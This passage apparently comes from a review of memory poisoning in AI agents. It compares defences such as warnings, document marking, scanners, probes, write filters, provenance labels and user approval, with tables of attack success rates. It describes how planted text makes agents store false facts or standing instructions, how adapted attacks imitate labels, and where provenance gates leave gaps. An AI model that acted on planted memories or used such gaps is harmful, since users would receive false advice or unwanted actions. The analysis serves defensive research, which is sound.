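An automated search called GEPA produced the optimised warning. A model read records of the warning's failures and proposed new versions, and the search scored each version on whether it blocked attacks while still letting users save things. For marking, the harness put labels before and after the document and added a reminder that the document's content was untrusted. The fourth defence combined marking with the plain warning.

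The table shows write rates for false memories about the user. In each pair, the first figure is for the original attack and the second is for an attack adapted to the defence. To adapt the attack, the researchers reran their search for attack text with the defence switched on. A single 0% means that neither attack ever worked.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Marking and plain warning |
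|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

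The plain warning stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that a warning tested on one model will protect another. Marking alone also had different effects on two models from the same company. GPT-5.5 saved less than 5% of the false memories, while GPT-5.4 still saved most of them.

For every model except DeepSeek, at least one defence kept the write rate below 4% under both attacks. On DeepSeek, the lowest write rate under the adapted attack was 25.2%. The researchers didn't combine marking with the optimised warning, which looks like the obvious next step. False memories about how an agent should work showed a similar pattern, but their write rates were mostly lower. With the optimised warning, for example, Kimi's write rate rose from 2.5% to 37.5% when the attack was adapted.

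### How well the warnings hold up

The optimised warning depends closely on the attack used to develop it. After a first round of optimisation against a weaker attack, the best version handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly. On a new set of 24 cases with the stronger attack, it handled 6 correctly. A second round of optimisation raised this to 24 of 24, but adapted attacks then got past the warning on several models.

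The researchers developed the warning using Kimi K2.5, but an adapted attack still got that model to write to memory in 38% of cases. The failures therefore can't be due only to using the warning on models it wasn't developed with. The researchers suggest that Kimi follows this style of instruction less well.

The search tuned the adapted attacks on a small stand-in model, so an attacker who could test against the real product might do better. Some adapted attacks did worse than the original attack, as on Sonnet with the plain warning. In a separate experiment with marked documents, the write rate for false memories about the user ranged from 3% to 61% on Kimi, depending only on where the planted text was in the document. On GPT-5.5 it stayed between 3% and 8%. The table's low figures for marking on Kimi are therefore unreliable.

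Some of the adapted attacks imitated the labels around the document, which made it harder for the model to identify where the untrusted text ended. The labels in these tests were fixed. A harness could generate unpredictable labels for each document, which should make them harder to imitate but wouldn't help if the model ignores them.

The two warnings did little damage to ordinary use. In 840 trials, users directly asked an assistant to remember something about them, and it wrote to memory in all but one. The saved text matched the request in 95.1% of trials, and most mismatches were due to dropped details. But none of these requests involved a document, so the trials don't show whether an assistant would still save the deadline in a contract if a user asked it to.

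The optimised warning has two other drawbacks. Under its rules, the assistant answers the user's question without mentioning the planted instruction, so the user doesn't learn that the document is malicious. The rules also allow the assistant to save content whenever the user requests it in their own message, so the warning might not have stopped the false claims in Zhang and colleagues' forum tests, which got into the notes after such requests.

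### Scanners and activity detectors

A scanner is a separate model that reads the document first. Pulipaka and colleagues prompted five open models to flag any document that contained planted instructions and to output the first and last words of the planted passage. The harness could then cut out the passage and keep the rest.

The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the malicious documents and located the planted passage in 96% to 99%, depending on the set of documents. The smallest model flagged 68% to 86% and located the passage in 34% to 47%. None of the five scanners flagged a clean document.

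These figures are excellent, but the planted passages came from 20 fixed templates, many of them in conspicuous formats. The researchers report no test with text written to evade the scanner. A clean document that discusses prompt injection and quotes an example would also be a harder test than an ordinary news article or patent.

An activity detector uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a document. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell malicious documents from clean ones using these numbers. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

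The best probes that used a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99 with only 125 training documents. Moving the planted text within the document changed the scores by less than 0.005, so the probes don't seem to share the weakness that marking had on Kimi.

The probes transferred poorly from one model to another. After a simple conversion to shared coordinates, they scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on a new model, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's activity to line up with the other's before applying the probes raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.85, not far below the 0.77 to 0.88 for the same kind of probe trained on the new model itself. But the rotation requires access to the internal activity of both models, which outside developers don't have for closed models such as GPT-5.5. The companies that run those models could train their own probes.

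Probes look promising because they don't rely on the model to follow a warning. But Pulipaka and colleagues trained them to detect planted instructions to write to memory, and a forum post praising a version of a library contains no such instruction.

### Posts with no instruction to detect

An input filter caught every comment with an explicit instruction but let through almost all of Seo and colleagues' slanted comments. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports a similar but smaller gap for four prompt-injection defences. In the table, content with explicit signs includes commands and heavy repetition, while content without them includes false facts and invented records of past successes.

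| Defence | Caught, explicit signs | Caught, no explicit signs | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor did best, probably in part because it uses a much larger model than the others. DataFilter flagged harmless content more often than harmful content.

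The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning and concluded that accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. That slightly understates the improvement in CommandSans, which caught more attacks while its false alarms fell from 45% to 9%. But none of the three caught more than 47% of the content without explicit signs, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. A well-written false fact about a network or a library looks like a true one, which limits how much more training on wording can help.

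Checking for false statements can't stop every harmful memory, because some form from genuine records. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn rules of behaviour from records of past tasks. In one test, all the records were genuine, but the researchers controlled which ones the agent kept. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly on 28.8% of questions after learning from a misleading selection, and on 96.2% of the same questions after learning from the full set.

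The researchers also tried five defences on this model against five kinds of manipulation, which succeeded 58.8% of the time on average. A keyword filter made no difference. Sanitising the memory lowered the average by 0.3 percentage points, and using a language model as a judge lowered it by 1.3. Two more elaborate defences, Task Shield and A-MemGuard, lowered it by 4.5 and 8.2 points. Most of A-MemGuard's benefit came from cases where the attacker had reordered the records.

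Pan and colleagues set up these manipulations themselves, so the results don't show how often an outsider could achieve them. They still show that checking each record for false or malicious content can miss the problem, because the harm may come from what is missing.

### Filtering the entries themselves

A filter at the memory write checks the note an agent is about to save, not the page it came from. This leaves less text to check than filtering everything the agent reads, because agents save only a small part of it. However, the note may not contain the page's original wording. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), a keyword filter on writes gave exactly the same results as no defence for all six models tested, because the models' own notes were what persisted.

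Seo and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1, read each memory record and decide whether it was slanted in a way that could influence the user's decisions. OpenClaw doesn't signal when it writes to memory, so their program watches the memory folder and removes a flagged record just after it appears. The user can still see the original comment in the day's summary.

The filter caught 82.1% of 7,000 planted records and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 harmless ones. It caught 98.4% of the planted records about public figures and 91.4% of those about celebrity rumours, but only 69.3% of those containing advertising and 63.0% of those about politics. The weak result on advertising matters because companies have already tried to plant recommendations for themselves in people's assistants.

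The false positive rate may be higher in practice. Seo and colleagues measured it on neutral comments from a public collection, but a personal agent's memory contains many opinions it is supposed to keep. A user may prefer one airline, dislike a car brand or support a candidate. A filter that looks for slant could easily flag these entries, since the same sentence can be a real preference or a planted one depending on who said it.

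Some entries are also harmless on their own and do harm only in combination or in a particular later situation. Gao and colleagues found that write-time checks worked much better on a single openly harmful entry than on entries like these. A filter strict enough to block every innocent-looking part of such an attack would also block many ordinary facts.

### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

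Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memory entries over several months, and 10 of them are planted. At Seo and colleagues' rates, the filter would catch about 8 of the planted entries (0.821 × 10) and miss about 2. It would also flag about 55 of the 990 harmless entries (0.056 × 990), so only about 13% of the flagged entries would be planted.

In general, if a share *p* of entries is planted, and the filter catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

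*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of alarms that are correct falls to about 1.4% when one entry in 1,000 is planted. When one in 100 is planted, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8%, one seventh of the measured rate, for half the alarms to be correct.

The formula also shows why a filter can look much better on a balanced test set than in everyday use. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a memory write, quarantines it or holds it for review. Its 1,000 test scenarios, all generated by GPT-4, include 300 attacks. If 30% of memory entries were planted, as in that test set, 86% of the alarms from Seo and colleagues' filter would be right.

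If flagged entries were deleted automatically, the user in the example would lose about one in 18 harmless notes. Holding the entries for review would save those notes but require 64 decisions, most of them about harmless notes.

The little evidence on how defences affect ordinary use is fairly encouraging. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. A model that screened each turn before the memory system processed it blocked 3 of 750 turns, the same three in each of three runs. Screening increased token use by 1.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy when the agent later answered questions about the conversations, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

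However, blocking a single turn by mistake also changed what the memory system extracted from later turns. In one conversation, only 31% of the agent's answers still matched the undefended agent's word for word. Bhowmik also tested a check that blocks anything not written by the user, but it never blocked anything because every turn in the data counted as the user's. For an agent that reads a forum all day, the same check would block the post about the login library, along with everything useful the agent had read there.

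### Asking the user

The harness can also show the user each new entry and save it only if the user approves. This should work well for false claims about the user. People know whether they have diabetes or want every finished report copied to an outside address, so a false entry would look strange to them even if its source isn't shown.

Approval is much less useful for the library. The developer needs the agent's advice because they don't know which version is safe, so a note that a certain version is ready for production gives them no reason to object. Showing them that the claim came from a stranger's forum post would help. An agent that reads the forum during a heartbeat would also have to hold its notes until the owner returned, and the owner might then approve the whole batch at once.

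There is little evidence on how carefully people would check. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test user review. *Ask, Forget, Repair* has confirmation prompts that show the source, but they appear when the agent is about to act, not when it saves. Its experiments use a simulated user who is assumed to approve every correct value and 10% of the planted ones. Real users might do better at first and worse after many prompts. When Walsh played the victim of his own email attack, the agent's warnings reassured him, which is a bad sign, though only one person's reaction.

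Under the same 10% assumption, if the user in the invented example reviews every write, they make 1,000 decisions and stop 9 of the 10 planted entries. If they review only the writes that Seo and colleagues' filter flags, they make about 64 decisions and stop about 7. Reviewing only flagged writes gives slightly less protection but requires far fewer decisions, and people may pay more attention to 64 prompts than to 1,000. If the user gets careless and approves half the planted entries they see, they stop 5 when reviewing every write and 4 when reviewing only flagged ones.

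A "yes" in the chat is weak evidence that the user agreed to a particular memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, the attack that waits for the user's assent often got content into memory after only a routine reply from the user. It would be safer for the harness, not the model, to display the exact entry and its source, and to accept approval only through a separate control that text on a web page can't operate.

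## What can limit the harm once something has been stored?

Some bad entries will get past any filter, so developers also need controls that work on what the agent has already read or saved. They can keep background reading out of the user's conversation, limit what an entry can affect based on its source, rank doubtful entries lower, check actions before the agent takes them, and delete bad entries afterwards. Most of these controls don't depend on how a text is worded, so they are more likely than a filter to work against the forum post about the login library.

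### Separate sessions for background reading

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reading the forum in a separate session would probably have kept most of the false claims out of the notes, because an agent without the forum thread in its context has no false claims to save when the user asks for notes. This is an inference from how the tests worked, not a measured result.

George Zhang's code change *Heartbeat* (2026) added this option to OpenClaw on March 14, 2026, but it has never been the default. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* still listed the setting as off in October. The scheduled check that has since replaced heartbeats also uses the main conversation, although the owner can edit or permanently delete that check.

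According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, a job that a user sets up during a conversation will by default run separately, read a limited part of the recent conversation, and post only its final message back. A forum thread that the job reads stays out of the conversation, but a recommendation in the final message gets in.

Full isolation makes an agent worse at judging which news matters to its owner, and it leaves the shared memory files open. Walsh's false claim passed through those files. OpenClaw now stops background sessions from supplying candidates for long-term memory, but a job with file-editing tools can still change the memory files directly. The owner can restrict a job's tools, so a job that only reads a forum could run without tools for editing files or running commands.

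Isolation works the same way on a false claim as on an instruction, but it gives no protection when the user opens a malicious document in the main conversation, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests.

### Letting the source set the limits

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends recording where each entry came from when the agent writes it, but doesn't test the idea. The record is most useful if ordinary code, rather than the model, decides how the agent may use the entry. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, works this way. Each piece of data has a label, and combined data takes the label of its least trusted part, as in Xu and colleagues' rule for summaries. Before the program acts, it applies a fixed rule to check whether data with that label may influence the action. Such a rule might let text from a web page inform an answer but not create a standing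 instruction or determine who receives a payment.

A label on stored content has to outlast the session. *MemLineage* (2026) contrasts its design with Fides, a planner that tracks labels through a sequence of tool calls and refuses any call that breaks the policy. MemLineage keeps the same kind of check but attaches the label to the memory entry.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) traces a similar case on the memory system Mem0, with a secret instead of a false claim. On day 1, the agent saves a confidential revenue forecast, and the tracking software saves the forecast's label alongside it. On day 4, in a new session, the agent retrieves the note and uses it in an operations report. The software restores the label at the start of that session, so it can still link the report to the original document.

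### The forum post under OpenClaw's rules

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) notes that OWASP lists memory poisoning as ASI06 among its risks for agentic applications. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* cites the same entry and argues that developers should control where memories come from, because scanning can't reliably catch false facts. OpenClaw gives each indexed memory one of four origins: the owner, the agent working from the owner's content, untrusted outside content, or the system. It stores the origin in a database, separate from the note's text, so writing in a note that it came from the owner doesn't make it trusted.

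Suppose the agent fetches the forum page on Monday and writes its note in the same turn. The fetching tool marks its result as coming from the network, so OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes for the rest of that turn as untrusted. This safeguard is recent, since an older copy of *Memory architecture* from July 2026 describes it as work still to do.

The note goes into Monday's file with the untrusted label. Dreaming then drops the note before the candidates for MEMORY.md reach any model, no matter how often the agent has recalled it. On Thursday the developer asks which version to install, and a search finds the note. OpenClaw marks it as untrusted content when passing it to the model. The agent may still mention the note, but the developer has a chance to learn that it came from a stranger.

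This protection appears to have a gap, because the untrusted status ends with the user's next message while the forum page stays in the context. If the developer comes back on Monday evening and asks the agent to save what it learned that day, the agent writes the note in a new turn with no network result in it. Going by the documented rules, the note would then count as the agent's own. False claims got into memory this way in the forum tests, so this case would be worth testing first.

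The documentation describes other gaps. Only tools that declare a network source trigger the untrusted status, and reading a local file doesn't, even if the file came from the web. Direct edits to memory files also bypass dreaming's checks, although OpenClaw checks a file's provenance before loading it automatically. The documentation gives no attack success rate for the design, and according to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, the gate doesn't guarantee protection against every poisoning attack.

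*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, keeps track of labels on local files across sessions by storing the labels in the file system. A file that an agent downloaded on Monday keeps its label when another session opens it on Thursday. The drawback is that Flowsh labels cautiously, giving each output the label of every input that might have influenced it.

### Showing a label or enforcing it

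A developer could show the label to the model and trust it to be careful. *Ask, Forget, Repair* compared this approach with enforcement by software. In its simulated back office, an agent handled invoices and reports for twenty invented companies over 60 sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items. A third were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address, a third contradicted something the user had said, and a third supplied a detail the user had never given, such as a supplier's bank account.

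With enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action. If a payment or message would have used an untrusted detail, the software showed the user the detail and its source and asked for confirmation. The simulated user approved one in ten of the planted details. In the table, attack success is the share of all planted items, saved or not, that later caused a wrong action. The last three columns come from runs without an attacker and show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

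| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels shown | Attack success, enforced | Unaided, no defence | Unaided, labels shown | Unaided, enforced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
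| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models but clearly not enough for Llama and Terra. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and the model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When the model had only untrusted information, Llama acted on it in 347 of 349 cases and Terra in 145 of 214, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. The login library is an example of the second case, because the developer has no earlier decision for the agent to prefer.

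The identical 86% in the last column follows from the design of the test. Fifteen legitimate details arrived only in outside documents, and each required one exchange with the user before the software stored it as the user's own statement. Those 15 exchanges amount to about 14% of the 105 requests, which leaves 86%. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, and reusing a fact requires no further exchange. A bookkeeping agent with a few regular suppliers would rarely need to ask, while a research agent that relies on a new source for every task would ask constantly.

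These rules work on false details as well as on instructions. Without a defence, false details were the greater danger. Planted instructions affected only Llama and Luna, but false details that filled a gap succeeded in 44% to 100% of cases on every model except Haiku.

However, the zeros cover only actions, because drafts didn't count as successful attacks. With labels shown, Terra used untrusted details in 107 of the 114 drafts for which it had no better ones. A person who copies a wrong account number from a draft and sends a payment to it still loses the money. The planted texts were also simple, and the simulated user always knew the right answer when the agent asked. If a real user looked up the account number in the attacker's email and typed it into the chat, it would become a trusted statement.

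### When one summary has several sources

Labels are hardest to maintain when an agent summarises, because one sentence of the summary can combine the user's decision with a stranger's suggestion. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls for research on labels that survive paraphrasing. Treating everything derived from outside content as untrusted would be safer, but it could block much of an agent's useful work.

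In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, when labels were shown but not enforced, the software could merge the user's statements with outside notes on the same subject. The merged entry became untrusted and expired after 20 sessions, so the user's statements were lost too. In runs without an attacker, 55 of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart during merging ended the repeated questions, which is why four of the six models did better with enforcement than with labels alone. The paper also cites Zhan and colleagues, whose agents completed only about 5% of tasks when each merged memory took the most restrictive label among its sources.

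Labels can cover a whole session or a single memory, and each choice has a drawback. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes labelling whole sessions as missing nothing but unusable, since one web excerpt makes everything from that session untrusted. Labelling each memory separately is more practical, but the software must work out which source supports which memory, and an attacker can write text that obscures the connection. AgentKernel labels each memory despite this risk and separately limits what each tool can do, so the limits still apply if a label is wrong.

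When the memory flush writes to a file that mixes sources, OpenClaw cautiously treats the whole file as coming from its least trusted source. One line from the forum could therefore keep the developer's own decisions in Monday's notes out of MEMORY.md.

### Weighing memories by trust and age

A gentler approach keeps every entry but ranks less trusted or older ones lower when the agent searches its memory. In the January 2026 defence study, Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score fell as an entry aged, and the agent would ignore entries below a threshold. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were malicious.

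All 82 entries had the maximum score of 1. In a simulation, the usual threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them, and no other threshold could have separated the malicious entries from the harmless ones. This was the case even though the scoring could compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a working hospital system couldn't do. When a score depends on how convincing an entry looks, an attacker can raise it by writing convincingly. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* makes the same criticism and caps an entry's trust at the level its source deserves.

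Scores based on the source also have problems. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested them on Aegis, an open-source memory system from the author's company. On 120 questions about long chat histories, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0% when the attack added three plainly worded false statements per question, about 1.2% of the stored text.

Aegis adds up several terms to rank a memory. With the others equal, the ranking depends on

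*wₛ* × similarity + *wₜ* × trust,

where *wₛ* and *wₜ* are fixed weights. Trust is 0 for untrusted content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry therefore ranks above one of the user's if its lead in similarity is greater than

0.7 *wₜ* / *wₛ*.

With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, a similarity lead of 0.175 is enough to offset a false statement's lower trust score. The false statements repeated the wording of the question, which gave them a lead of 0.32. The default defence therefore made almost no difference, and accuracy was 31.7%.

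Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the necessary lead to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But the same weights reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% when there was no attack and the true answers were in the untrusted entries. The search didn't return the right memory for any question. In nearly all of these failures, the agent at least said it didn't know instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

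This is a serious drawback for any agent meant to learn from the web. The developer wants to know what other people say about the library, and a system that ranks all outside content low would also rank a genuine warning about the security hole low. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries can be untrusted, so that some always get through, but hasn't built this.

Other designs look better on narrower tests. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), which used small models that run on a user's device, injection succeeded about 80% of the time without a term for provenance (where a memory came from) and never with it. That result depends on correct provenance labels, and forging them weakened the protection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) has a language model check each retrieved memory against the current request and how far its source can be trusted. The check can discard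 an unverifiable claim from an outside source even if it contains no instruction, but it would also discard many true claims.

An entry's age is a poor guide to whether it is true. OpenClaw's search halves an entry's score every 30 days, so Monday's note of the forum claim still has 93% of its score on Thursday, while a decision the developer recorded two months earlier has only 25%. If both have the same importance, the older entry would need to match the question almost four times as well to rank above the forum claim. Decay limits how long a planted entry stays prominent, but it can help the attacker while that entry is new. Deleting entries after a set time removes true facts too. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama always found the detail they needed without a defence, but with enforcement and a 20-session limit, it was missing in 1% to 4% of requests.

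### Checks before an action

Controls can also stop the attack just before the agent pays, sends or installs something. Bhowmik groups these as act-time defences. They can compare the action with what the user has just asked for, or with evidence from outside the agent's memory.

Checking the agent's actions against the user's request works best on planted instructions. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the agent also tries to send a copy to an unknown address, nothing in the request calls for the second action. The enforced rules in *Ask, Forget, Repair* blocked all such extra actions because, whenever untrusted memory was in the model's context, the software refused any action that the model couldn't attribute to a permitted memory.

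A false claim usually passes this check. The developer asked the agent to install the library, so installing the vulnerable version appears to follow that request. Xie and colleagues point out that one task can involve both the user's aim and the attacker's. They propose limits on how far stored information may influence actions, but they don't test any.

For the library, an independent check is useful. In the forum tests, web search helped somewhat, but the agent decided whether to use it. The harness could instead look up the exact version in a public list of known vulnerabilities before every installation, whatever the agent's notes contain. This should add little overhead, but the proposal has no measurements behind it, and it helps only where a reliable public record exists. No such record would show which of two restaurants is better. For a supplier's new bank account, confirmation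 has to come from somewhere other than the email that announced it, such as a phone call to a number already on file.

The alternative is to ask the user, but how well this works depends on how carefully people read the prompts. When the simulated user approved half of the planted details instead of a tenth, attack success with enforcement rose from 5% to 15% on Llama and from 0% to 4% on Terra. It stayed at 0% on Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, which never triggered a prompt because they never tried to act on an untrusted detail.

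OpenClaw can hold a command from a scheduled job until the owner approves it. If the owner chooses "Always allow", later runs of that job skip this approval within the scope of the permission. This is convenient for a nightly backup, but it also removes the check on a command whose details come from memory.

### Removing bad entries

Deletion requires somebody to notice a problem and then find everything that came from it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* tested the second step by withdrawing every malicious document at the end of each run. When the agent's notes didn't record which document they came from, 67% to 93% of the planted items it had saved remained, compared with none when the notes had provenance labels. The test didn't measure how many legitimate memories were also deleted. That number could be large, because every note from a session carried the labels of the documents read in it.

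OpenClaw has a command that lets the owner delete every tracked memory entry that came from a chosen session, after previewing the effects, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026). OpenClaw built it mainly to handle employees leaving a company and legal requests to erase personal data. When dreaming merges two entries, ordinary code records the sources of both on the merged entry. If an entry has several sources, the command deletes all of it, because no model tries to remove only the part that came from the chosen session. OpenClaw also records the session as forgotten, so that a later run of dreaming or indexing doesn't bring its contents back.

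Forgetting a whole session works on false claims and instructions alike, but it can also delete useful memories. An OpenClaw session can last for weeks, so forgetting the one in which the agent read the forum could delete many of the developer's own decisions. If the forum check had run in its own session, only the memories from that check would have to be deleted.

According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the command doesn't delete the original transcripts, untracked paraphrases or copies held by other agents. It reports direct edits to memory files but doesn't undo them. Suppose the agent installs the library on Thursday and records that the project now uses this version. That note comes from Thursday's session, so deleting Monday's session would probably leave it in place. Such derived notes were common in Yang and colleagues' tests, and they are the hardest copies to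 find because they describe something that really happened.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also recommends version histories and rollback, as in databases. Restoring last week's memory would remove the note and the entries derived from it, but it would also erase everything the agent has properly learned since. None of these methods uninstalls the library, so the developer has to do that separately and check what else the agent did while it relied on the note.
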